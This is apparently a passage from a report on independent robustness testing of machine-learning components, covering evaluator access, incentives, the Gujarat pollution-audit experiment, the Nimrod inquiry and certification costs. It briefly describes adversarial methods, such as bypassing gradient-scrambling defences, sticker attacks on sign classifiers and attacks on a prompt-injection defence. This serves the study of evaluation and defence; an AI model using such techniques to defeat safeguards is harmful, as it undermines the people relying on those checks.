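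OpenAI and the investigators had planned two days on site. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for six days in total, after they raised questions about how it had put the data together and later pointed out gaps in it. This was an incident investigation, not a robustness test, but an evaluator with a single short visit would face the same difficulty, because evaluators often cannot tell what is missing until they have done a first analysis.

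A remote interface avoids the travel. The evaluator sends an image and a request, the developer's server runs the model, and the interface returns a gradient or an activation. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if the evaluator can run any white-box test this way but cannot copy the weights. The arrangement protects the weights only if the answers don't give them away. In the simplest possible model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results,

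$$s(x)=w\cdot x\quad\Rightarrow\quad\nabla_x s(x)=w,$$

so a single gradient contains every weight. A deep network gives away much less per request, but the developer still has a reason to limit how many requests an evaluator can make.

Limits on access can also make the test misleading. If the firm's defence scrambles gradients, an interface that returns only the gradient of the whole model will return scrambled ones, and the classifier will look robust. Tramèr and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to run the image forward through the real model but replace the layer that scrambles gradients with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. This requires an interface that lets the evaluator choose the loss and swap out individual layers. Casper and colleagues say that designing interfaces that are flexible, complete and secure is still an open research problem. In one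 proposal, evaluators would develop their tests on a mock version of the model and data, and the developer would then run the finished tests on the real ones.

A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. It lets an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights or revealing the attacks to the developer. The developer loads the weights, the evaluator loads the attack code, and only results that both have agreed to release come out. Because the developer never sees the attacks, it cannot train the next version to resist them. But an evaluator who sees only a final score cannot watch an attack fail and work out why, which is how people usually improve adaptive attacks. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say that such tools still need to become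 more efficient for large computations, and that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time.

A developer can also disclose information in stages. It might start with documents and query access, and share the weights only if the evaluator explains which doubt they would settle. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few members of the evaluation team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Findings can be released in stages too. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the reasoning the models wrote before answering. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve non-public evidence for release. The risk for a customer is that the published version leaves out a doubt that was in the private one.

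Confidentiality terms support all these arrangements by protecting trade secrets, including know-how that an evaluator might carry from one developer to another. Casper and colleagues think a developer's own employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire from each other. Evaluators can also add technical protections. METR (2026) lets its researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to work on, and restricts most of its services to approved devices. One drawback is that fewer colleagues can check the work.

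How well outsiders can test also depends on how much time they have. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. They suggest that evaluators with more time, in some cases over 20 working days, can design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes and run the tests again. They propose three levels of access, with deeper access to the model and fuller information about it at each level. They would reserve the deepest level for cases such as a large jump in capabilities or a release decision that depends on the result.

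The most demanding forms of access are not yet possible for the largest models. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, and at the highest an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. Giving outsiders access to a road-sign classifier is much easier. The firm could lend the laboratory a copy for the test, on a laptop with no network connection and under a confidentiality agreement.

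### Access to people

Some of what an evaluator needs to know is not written down. An engineer at the road-sign firm might remember that the team abandoned one kind of attack because it was too slow, or that the classifier does badly on signs photographed from below. The AI auditor Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents can do no more than one with none, and that auditors mainly need access to people. He also wants the audit team to match the development team role for role, because nobody can audit a job they don't understand. The firm's audit team would then need someone who knows how to collect and label images as well as someone who can attack a classifier.

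Chiodo overstates the point for robustness testing, since Tramèr and colleagues accomplished a lot using papers and code. But conversations can save an evaluator days of guesswork, and they matter more when a component is part of a large private system. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators of AI incidents need to talk to staff, run the models themselves, read complete transcripts and search the training data, among other things. However, evaluators who spend a lot of time with staff may become reluctant to criticise them, which Chiodo fears will happen if companies give evaluators desks in their offices.

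Employees must also feel able to speak. In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, became public. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang said the company's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked for it to be removed. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and worried that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors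 less access.

OpenAI rejects this account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals to METR. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also denies abandoning its safety commitments.

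The public evidence does not settle who is right, but an engineer who is unsure what the firm allows will probably tell an evaluator less. The vehicle maker could reduce this problem by writing the rules into its contract with the firm. The contract would name the engineers who may talk to the evaluator, list what they may share without asking permission, and specify who decides about the rest. It could also forbid the firm from punishing anyone for an answer within those rules.

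## What incentives do evaluators have, and can rules correct them?

Researchers whose careers depend on publishing gain from breaking a component, while laboratories that the developer chooses and pays gain from passing it. A field experiment in India found that new rules on who chooses, pays and checks evaluators can greatly reduce their bias towards passing. But an evaluator with no reason to favour the developer can still test a component badly.

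### Evaluators who gain from a break

An academic usually gets a paper out of breaking a published defence but nothing out of trying and failing. This gives skilled people a reason to look for weaknesses that developers missed, which benefits the public. But it also tempts them to pick targets that look weak, to assume a stronger attacker than the developer did, and to count failures that hardly matter.

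Evaluators' choice of target distorts the published record, but it stops mattering once a customer names the component. The other two temptations remain. Suppose an evaluator has spent a week failing to fool the road-sign classifier with stickers that cover a tenth of the sign. An attack works at 15% coverage, and the evaluator may be tempted to report it because "stickers fool stop sign detector" makes a better headline than a list of failed attacks. The evaluator could also claim success after a small sticker makes the 3 on a "30 mph" sign look like an 8 and the classifier reads "80 mph", even though most drivers would read it the same way. Or the evaluator could report that the classifier misread 150 of 1,000 signs under attack, without mentioning that it misreads 40 of them without stickers.

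Published attacks, like published defences, can look stronger than they are. For example, sticker attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tested them on real cars, though this was partly because the cars store signs in memory.

Even a careful, successful attack can be open to dispute. Nasr and colleagues achieved their highest success rate against MELON, the defence with a secret prompt, when they knew exactly how it worked. A developer who had promised security only while the prompt stayed secret could reasonably reject that result, but would still have to account for the lower success rate they achieved without that knowledge. Reporting both rates makes the dispute much less important.

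An evaluator who wants a headline may also stop testing too soon. One dramatic failure is enough for a paper, but it doesn't refute the firm's claim of 80% robust accuracy, which allows for 200 failures in 1,000 signs. To test that claim, the evaluator has to keep attacking the remaining signs, even after the results stop being interesting.

The bias towards a break has one great advantage for the customer, because a break is easy to check. The evaluator hands over the altered image, and anyone with the classifier can run it on that image. A laboratory that reports a pass has no comparable evidence to hand over.

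### Evaluators who gain from a pass

In most industries with private auditors, the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and receives the report. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) knew of no exception to the practice of companies hiring their auditors directly. An auditor known for leniency wins more work, and one who reports bad news may lose the client.

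Credit ratings provide some evidence that it matters who pays an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

A robustness laboratory can please its client without writing anything false. In the Ensemble Diversity case, a laboratory could have stopped the attack after 50 steps instead of 250, said so, and given the client a figure twice as high. Its staff might not notice that they were less eager to continue than they would have been with a different client.

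Shopping around also helps a weak component when every laboratory is honest. Suppose each laboratory passes 15% of weak classifiers, as in the earlier example, and the firm hires three of them but submits only the best report. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes a weak classifier is

$$1-(1-0.15)^3\approx 39\%.$$

Laboratories that use similar attacks would tend to miss the same weaknesses, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 15% unless the three laboratories always agreed.

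Evaluators can depend on developers for access as well as payment. Brundage and colleagues observe that AI companies usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Even an unpaid evaluator therefore has a reason to please the developer if it needs permission to return next year.

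### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that rules can correct this bias comes from audits of factory pollution. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hires a private audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

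On paper, the system already had strong safeguards. Every audit team needed members with relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Some auditors were evidently not taking the measurements, since plants in the comparison group that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a full set of measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000.

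Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random for the new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
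- **Central payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a fund that the researchers had raised. The fee covered the cost of proper measurement and left a modest profit.
- **Back-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would check.
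- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

For the bonus, the researchers compared the auditor's reading $a_p$ for each pollutant $p$ with the back-check reading $b_p$, and divided the difference by $\sigma_p$, the standard deviation of the back-check readings:

$$\Delta_p=\frac{a_p-b_p}{\sigma_p}.$$

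They then averaged these scores over water pollutants and over air pollutants, and took the mean of the two.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that were under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit for airborne particles and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit and 19% in that band. Across all pollutants, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the auditors' reports than in the back-checks.

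The new rules cut this false reporting by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end it. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14% in that range.

In Gujarat, some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new scheme. This is encouraging because some psychologists had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are close to a client, yet these auditors became more truthful when the money and the checks changed.

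About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants in the comparison group. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the average effect, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

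Only the dirtiest plants seem to have cleaned up, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases when a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit. More truthful reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

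The experiment tested the four parts as one package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The bonus may have had its own effect, since reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new rules just when it began. The parts also seem to depend on each other. A plant that picks its own auditor will look for a lenient one even if a central fund pays, and an auditor whom nobody checks can take both the higher fee and a bribe. Duflo and colleagues add that two years may be too short to reveal every problem, since back-checkers and auditors might eventually collude.

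### What carries over to robustness testing

Random assignment and a flat central fee should work about as well for road-sign classifiers as for waste water, because they make the evaluator's income independent of the result. The fee must also cover the work. If a proper attack on the classifier takes two specialists ten days, a laboratory's offer to do it for the price of two days is a warning sign, as cheap audits were in Gujarat.

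Robustness laboratories are less interchangeable than pollution auditors, though. Gujarat had 42 certified audit firms in the first year, all taking the same standard measurements. A laboratory that is good at attacking language models may be poor at attacking cameras, so the assigning body would have to choose among laboratories qualified to test the component. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex settings where an auditor needs time to learn about the client. Longer assignments would suit a component with its own defence code.

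Back-checks are only half as useful. Two teams that measure the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings, so a difference in either direction is a sign of error. Robustness has a true value within a fixed threat model, but no instrument reads it. If the first evaluator reports robust accuracy $r_1$ and the back-checker gets $r_2$ on the same images, both are upper bounds on the true figure $r$:

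$$r\le\min(r_1,r_2).$$

Suppose the evaluator reports robustness of 82%. If the back-checker gets 74%, the evaluator has overstated it by at least eight points. If the back-checker gets 88%, the customer learns only that the back-checker's attacks were weaker, not whether 82% is right.

This also makes back-checks a weaker threat. Let $V$ be the future business an evaluator expects to gain from a lenient report, $q$ the chance of a back-check, $d$ the chance that a back-check exposes the leniency, and $L$ what the evaluator then loses. For an evaluator who cares only about money, leniency pays if

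$$V>q\,d\,L.$$

In this example, $q$ is 20%, as in Gujarat, and the other figures are invented. If $V$ is £20,000 and a back-check always exposes leniency, a loss of £100,000 is enough to deter it. If the back-checker finds the missed weakness only 40% of the time, the loss has to be £250,000, which could bankrupt a small laboratory. But if random assignment cuts $V$ to £2,000, a loss of £25,000 is enough, even at the 40% detection rate. Random assignment therefore matters even more for robustness tests than for pollution audits, because back-checks of robustness tests are less likely to expose leniency.

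The Gujarat bonus would backfire if a customer copied it directly. An evaluator who earned more by agreeing with the back-checker would do best to run only the standard attacks that the back-checker was likely to run. A successful new attack would make the two figures disagree and reduce the evaluator's pay. A better rule would reduce the evaluator's pay only when the back-checker breaks signs that the evaluator missed. This would give evaluators a reason to lean towards reporting breaks, but the customer can check each one against the threat model. The customer could also base a bonus on classifiers with planted weaknesses, since it knows at least some of what the evaluator should find.

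Gujarat's results on pollution also suggest that truthful evaluation is more likely to work when failing has consequences. The road-sign firm is more likely to strengthen its classifier if the vehicle maker will reject one that scores below 80%. If the vehicle maker usually grants exceptions at 75%, the firm can expect one even if the evaluator reports the score truthfully.

### The Nimrod's independent adviser

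An outsider with no conflict of interest can still be incompetent or careless. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped, most likely during mid-air refuelling, and ignited on a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry's report of October 2009, concluded that a carefully prepared safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

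The Nimrod had a safety case with a named independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. BAE Systems, a successor of the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. The inquiry's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, says that BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and that the hot pipe was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much was still open. The project team later rated the fire risk as tolerable.

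QinetiQ sent people to the handover meetings and signed off BAE's work. According to Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, it did so without reading any of BAE's reports. It never clarified its role. It did not check whether BAE had assessed the risks appropriately or included evidence that they were under control. It sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports that QinetiQ's task manager either signed off reports without reading them or approved the sign-off. A second manager, who was responsible for ensuring that QinetiQ signed only what it should, failed to stop it.

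The Ministry was also at fault, because its project team did not read BAE's reports carefully and it failed to appoint a proper Independent Safety Advisor to audit the safety case. As a result, the outsider involved had a vague advisory role, and nobody had a clear duty to look for faults in the case.

A conflict of interest like the one in Gujarat does not explain this failure, because QinetiQ's customer, the Ministry, had every reason to want a safe aircraft. But the Ministry was also under pressure to cut costs, and nearly everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was "safe anyway". Haddon-Cave called QinetiQ's approach "fundamentally lax and compliant". A vehicle maker with a launch date could create the same pressure and complacency, and even an evaluator chosen by lottery and paid from a central fund could go along with it.

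Back-checks might have helped, because anyone who repeated a sample of QinetiQ's work would have discovered how little had been done. A precise job description might also have helped. A contract that requires the evaluator to deliver the altered images, the attack code and a log of every run would expose an evaluator who had run no attacks, though a log of weak attacks can look just as thorough as a log of good ones.

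The inquiry recommended an independent airworthiness authority, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in April 2010, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. But the inquiry also wanted the armed forces to write their own safety cases, with help from the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) complains in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* of consultants who had sometimes never seen the type of aircraft they wrote about, and of audits that examined the process and ignored the substance. By that reasoning, people who know the road-sign classifier and the car should write the assurance case, and the outsider should attack the classifier rather than review the paperwork.

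### Rules for choosing and paying evaluators

Each remedy below addresses one bias more than the other. Only the first two have experimental support, and only as part of the Gujarat package, so the entries are judgements.

| Remedy | Effect on the bias towards a pass | Effect on the bias towards a break |
|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns the evaluator | Strong | Weak |
| A common fund pays a flat fee | Strong with assignment, weak alone | Moderate |
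| Threat model fixed in advance | Moderate | Strong |
| Publication of failed attacks | Moderate | Strong |
| Right of reply for the developer | None, and may increase it | Strong |
| Adjudication of contested breaks | Moderate | Strong |
| Cooling-off periods | Moderate | Weak, unless they cover rivals |

A regulator, an industry body or a group of vehicle makers could assign evaluators and run the fund. Whoever does it must also be free of the developer's influence, or the developer can lobby for a lenient evaluator. The flat fee slightly improves academics' incentives, because it pays them for a month's work even if they find no failures, but their careers still depend on publications.

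Brundage and colleagues discuss "auditee pays" arrangements for companies that build the most capable AI models, and call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want auditors to disclose all financial ties, and companies to hire them on standard terms that prevent shopping for a favourable auditor. Standard terms would stop the road-sign firm from giving the job to whichever laboratory accepts the shortest test or lets the firm edit the report. The firm could still choose a laboratory with a reputation for leniency unless someone else made the choice. Disclosure is also of limited help, because a customer who learns that a laboratory earns half its income from the firm has reason to be suspicious but does not know how much to adjust the result.

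They also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the body that has overseen the accountants of American public companies since a reform in 2002. Duflo and colleagues point out that this reform left companies free to hire their own auditors. Congress did not require companies to rotate auditors, although three former heads of the financial regulator spoke in favour of doing so. Gujarat also accredited its auditors and could strike off dishonest firms, but false reports were still widespread. An oversight body would need to back-check results regularly, as well as punish auditors caught reporting falsely.

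Several contributors to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. These organisations would probably get more work if companies adopted the proposal. Customers should therefore be more sceptical of evaluators' claims about how much evaluation is needed, but they shouldn't dismiss the contributors' arguments about independence, which would restrict the contributors' own organisations too.

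Cooling-off periods address conflicts of interest created by an evaluator's past or future jobs. An evaluator who hopes to join the road-sign firm next year may go easy on it, and one who left the firm last year may be judging former colleagues' work or even their own. Brundage and colleagues therefore want waiting periods both before and after an evaluation. These rules would exclude some skilled evaluators from a small field, since many of the best attackers work for AI companies. The rules should also cover jobs with the developer's competitors, because an evaluator with ties to a rival supplier gains from breaking the component.

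### Keeping a break fair

The evaluator, the firm and the vehicle maker should agree on the threat model before anyone runs an attack. The evaluator then cannot raise the sticker limit from 10% to 15% after its attacks fail, and the firm cannot lower it to 5% after one succeeds. They should also agree on what counts as a failure, to avoid later disputes over signs that people would misread too. The agreement should not fix the attacks, because the evaluator needs to adapt them to the defence.

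A developer who writes the threat model alone can secure a pass by leaving out the attacks it expects to succeed. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures and criteria instead of using only those the company chose. For the classifier, the vehicle maker could write the threat model and let the evaluator object to it publicly. The report should still include findings outside the agreed limits, under a separate heading, because an attacker could use a larger sticker than those limits allow.

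An evaluator who must publish every attack, including those that failed, can get credit for a careful test that breaks nothing. Readers can also see when a laboratory has tried very little. The duty to publish has to start when the firm commissions the test, because a firm that registers each test with the vehicle maker before it begins cannot hire three laboratories and hide two of the reports. An evaluator who worries that the details would help criminals could give them to the vehicle maker and publish only a summary.

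The right of reply protects developers from evaluators' mistakes. The firm might notice that the evaluator resized the images wrongly or tested an old version of the classifier. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. This is hard because a developer can present almost any unwelcome judgement as an error of fact. The vehicle maker could give the firm ten working days to reply, publish the reply beside the report, and leave the final wording to the evaluator.

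Some disputes will remain. Suppose the evaluator finds a sticker that covers 9% of a stop sign's face but extends past the edge, and it lowers robust accuracy from 82% to 71%. The firm says the threat model allows stickers only on the sign, while the evaluator says it limits only how much of the face they cover. An adjudicator can check whether the attack works by running the images again. To decide whether it was allowed, the adjudicator has to interpret the agreed text and its purpose, which requires understanding both cars and attacks.

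The adjudicator should have no stake in the result. The vehicle maker may want to launch on time, and a panel of only academic attackers may sympathise with the evaluator. Common Criteria already has a suitable arrangement, in which the certification body reviews the laboratory's work but does not carry out the attacks.

Until the adjudicator decides, the break should stand in the assurance case as an open defeater. This costs the firm a few weeks if the break turns out to be unfair, whereas a vehicle maker that ignores a fair break may put cars on the road that drive through stop signs. If the adjudicator rules that the sticker was outside the threat model, the vehicle maker still has to decide whether the threat model was too narrow, because the sticker works whether or not the threat model covers it.

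## What would a mandate cost, and could smaller developers bear it?

An outside robustness test of a narrow component like the road-sign classifier would probably cost tens of thousands of pounds. A large supplier could easily afford this, but a small one that updates its model often could spend a noticeable share of its revenue on repeated tests. Whether the tests are worth the money depends mainly on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. AI agents are making it cheaper to find weak components, though a component that passes their tests may still be weak.

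### What certification costs elsewhere

The closest well-documented prices come from older security certifications, such as Common Criteria and FIPS 140, the American and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules (hardware or software that encrypts data).

*The Common Criteria*, a trade article by Jackson (2007), reports a typical cost for Common Criteria, and undated lecture slides from UT Austin give costs by assurance level. For FIPS 140, *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives estimates from ABI Research, a market research firm, and *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a talk by Lawlor (2025), gives estimates from a testing laboratory.

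| Certification | Cost | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, typical | $250,000 | 2 years | Jackson, 2007 |
| Common Criteria, EAL2 | $100,000–170,000 | 4–6 months | UT Austin, undated |
| Common Criteria, EAL4 | $300,000–750,000 | 1–2 years | UT Austin, undated |
| FIPS 140-3 | $200,000 or more | 18–30 months | ABI Research, before September 2026 |
| FIPS 140-3, lowest level | Not given | About 1 year | Lawlor, October 2025 |

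Prices for Common Criteria and FIPS 140 evaluations are a poor guide to the cost of robustness testing. A Common Criteria laboratory examines a whole product and a great deal of paperwork. Laboratories told the US Government Accountability Office that vendors took about six months on average to prepare the documents before testing could begin (*Information Assurance*, 2006). An evaluator who only attacks a classifier can skip most of that work. FIPS 140 laboratories check a cryptographic module against a detailed specification, so, unlike robustness evaluators, they don't have to invent attacks.

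Official estimates for AI are much lower. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that verifying a high-risk AI system worth about €170,000 would cost €3,000 to €7,500. That would pay for a few days of a specialist's time, too little for a serious adaptive attack on an unfamiliar defence.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Delays may be a better guide to the burden of a mandate than prices. A FIPS 140 validation typically took a year in 2025, of which testing accounted for only two to four months, by Lawlor's estimate. Much of the rest was spent waiting in a queue. There were 23 laboratories, but the government programme that reviews their reports had only about 15 people, and 236 modules were in process. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that one Intel module spent 341 days on the programme's list, 250 of them waiting for review. Another sec-certs entry shows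 that an Amazon module waited for at least 301 of its 377 days.

The queue has since shrunk. NIST's *Modules in Process List* for 24 November 2026 has 182 modules, and only 12 of the named ones were waiting for a first review. Eight of the 12 had joined since late October. The programme had planned to shorten the queue partly by reviewing simpler modules less fully. Approval can still take months, however. The software company SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*) and was still resolving reviewers' comments six months later.

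Common Criteria had the same bottleneck twenty years earlier. The number of products under evaluation in the American scheme rose from about 20 in 2002 to 142 in early 2006, but the scheme lost about ten of its validators in the 2005 fiscal year. GAO found that a new validator needed 12 to 24 months of training.

If a mandate takes effect before there are enough reviewers, its deadlines may have to be postponed. The European Union tightened its rules for medical devices, but the private bodies that certify them could not process the applications in time. In 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many existing devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028.

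A robustness mandate could create a backlog, particularly if a certification body has to check each evaluator's work. Licensing more laboratories would then only lengthen the certification body's queue. A regulator could start with the few most dangerous uses and add others as reviewers finish their training.

### The full price of one test

The laboratory's fee is only part of the cost. Suppose two specialists spend ten days attacking the road-sign classifier, at £1,500 a day each, for a fee of £30,000. Printing stickers and hiring a test track add £10,000, the firm's engineers spend £10,000 worth of time answering questions, and a short delay to the launch costs another £10,000, bringing the total to £60,000. (These figures are invented, as are the others in pounds below.) If the firm had to wait a year for a laboratory, the delay could cost far more than the test.

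Updates add to the cost because they can require new tests. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Older schemes allow some shortcuts. For example, a Common Criteria vendor could ask the American scheme to validate only what had changed. Isolating the changes is harder for an ML component, because a small amount of retraining can change how a classifier responds to every image.

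The firm also risks a leak of its weights or training data. Structured access lowers the risk, but a firm with one product has more to lose than a supplier with fifty. Secrecy can also make it hard for the public to learn whether testing works. Officials told GAO that evaluators found flaws in nearly every product, and that vendors made two or three fixes on average. But because of nondisclosure agreements between laboratories and vendors, the data needed to measure the scheme's effectiveness had never been collected.

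### When the tests pay for themselves

In the earlier example of 1,000 components, 750 passed their developers' tests and went on to an independent evaluator, who rejected 476 weak components and 19 robust ones. Let $c$ be the full cost of one test, $L$ the average loss when a customer accepts a weak component, and $V$ the value lost when a robust one is rejected. The tests are worth more than they cost if

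$$476\,L>750\,c+19\,V\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad L>1.58\,c+0.04\,V.$$

One low-stakes example is a component that sorts holiday photographs. Each test costs £30,000, a robust component is worth £50,000, and accepting a weak one costs £5,000 in complaints and repairs. The tests prevent losses of £2.4 million but cost £23.5 million, including the value of the robust components they reject. They would break even only if each test cost about £1,900.

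Suppose a robustness test for a road-sign classifier costs £60,000 and a robust component is worth £1 million. The tests would then cost £64 million in total, so they would be worthwhile if accepting a weak classifier costs more than about £134,000 on average, an amount that a single recall could easily exceed.

But $L$ is an average that includes weak classifiers nobody attacks. If $a$ is the chance that somebody exploits the weakness and $H$ is the harm when they do, then $L=aH$. If $H$ is £20 million, the tests are worth their cost when $a$ is above 0.7%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues doubted in 2019 that many people would profit from attacking road signs, and a sceptic could reasonably put $a$ below 0.7% for those. Somebody who can make money by fooling a payment system's fraud detector has a much stronger motive, so a mandate is easier to justify there even if each attack does less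 harm.

Whether a mandate saves more than it costs depends as much on the quality of the test as on the stakes. Suppose the evaluator only reruns the developers' attacks and so rejects about 17 weak classifiers and two robust ones. At the same price per test, the threshold for $L$ rises from £134,000 to about £2.8 million. A rerun should be cheaper, but a mandate that doesn't specify a serious attack could easily cost more than it saves.

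The result also depends on how many of the components are robust. If 800 of the 1,000 were robust, the evaluator would test 900 and reject 119 weak ones and 76 robust ones. The threshold would be about £1.1 million, mostly because of the robust classifiers lost. But a firm can often repair or defend a rejected classifier and submit it again, so $V$ may be only the cost of a delay and a second test. Developers may also submit better components if they expect a capable outsider to attack them, a benefit the calculation leaves out.

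### Could the road-sign firm afford it?

Suppose the firm has annual revenue of £1.5 million and releases four versions of its classifier a year. Fully testing all four would cost £240,000, or 16% of revenue. A competitor with revenue of £500 million would pay the same for a similar product, or about 0.05% of its revenue. The competitor may also have lawyers who know the process and engineers who can answer the evaluator's questions without stopping other work.

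In FCW's *GAO: Common Criteria is not common enough* (2006), the analyst Pescatore said that large vendors already knew the Common Criteria process and could afford to spend millions on evaluations, and that any education effort should focus on smaller ones. A mandate without relief for small developers would therefore tend to favour large suppliers. Some small firms would release fewer updates to save on testing, which could leave known weaknesses unrepaired for longer.

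The firm could reduce the cost by having one full test a year and a shorter check of each later version. In each check, the evaluator would repeat the most successful attacks and try a few new ones. If each of the three checks cost £10,000, the yearly total would be £90,000, or 6% of revenue. That is still a lot for a small firm, and a large change to the model would require another full test.

Cheaper forms of outside review exist, but they don't assess the same things as robustness testing. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype process that combines interviews with a rubric for grading how an organisation develops and uses an AI system. The researchers tried it on a tool that tags business documents and on one that helps allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second,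 for one to two hours each, so the interviews took at most 22 hours of staff time in total.

The interviews found real problems. One employee said the document tool existed because the business was eager to show it was doing something with AI, and another said nobody had asked for it. But Kim and colleagues collected no data on the models' performance and ran no attacks. They also did not report the cost of the process, which they name as a subject for later research. Both organisations had more than 1,000 employees, so the trial provides little evidence about small developers.

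Kim and colleagues also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. One of them, a lawyer at a large carmaker, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance, because internal teams often know the system better. If that attitude is common, voluntary testing will not spread far among the companies that buy road-sign classifiers.

### Ways to lighten the load

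A law or standard can exempt small developers, for instance with a revenue threshold like the one in Illinois's AI legislation. This would be the wrong exemption for road-sign classifiers, because a car that misses a stop sign is equally dangerous whatever the size of the firm that made its classifier. A threshold based on how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do follows the break-even rule more closely, and would exempt the photo sorter regardless of who made it.

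Shared laboratories would lower equipment costs because several suppliers could use the same track, cameras and attack software. Their staff would also learn from each classifier they tested. Sharing would not shorten any wait for government reviewers, and if a laboratory's tests missed a type of failure, they would miss it for every supplier that used the laboratory.

Testing all 750 road-sign classifiers in the example would cost £45 million. There is a fair argument for public subsidy, because people outside the firm and the vehicle maker would bear much of the harm from a missed stop sign. But taxpayers would then be paying for tests of products that earn private profits, so a levy on vehicle makers seems fairer. The levy could go into a central fund like the one that helped make pollution auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

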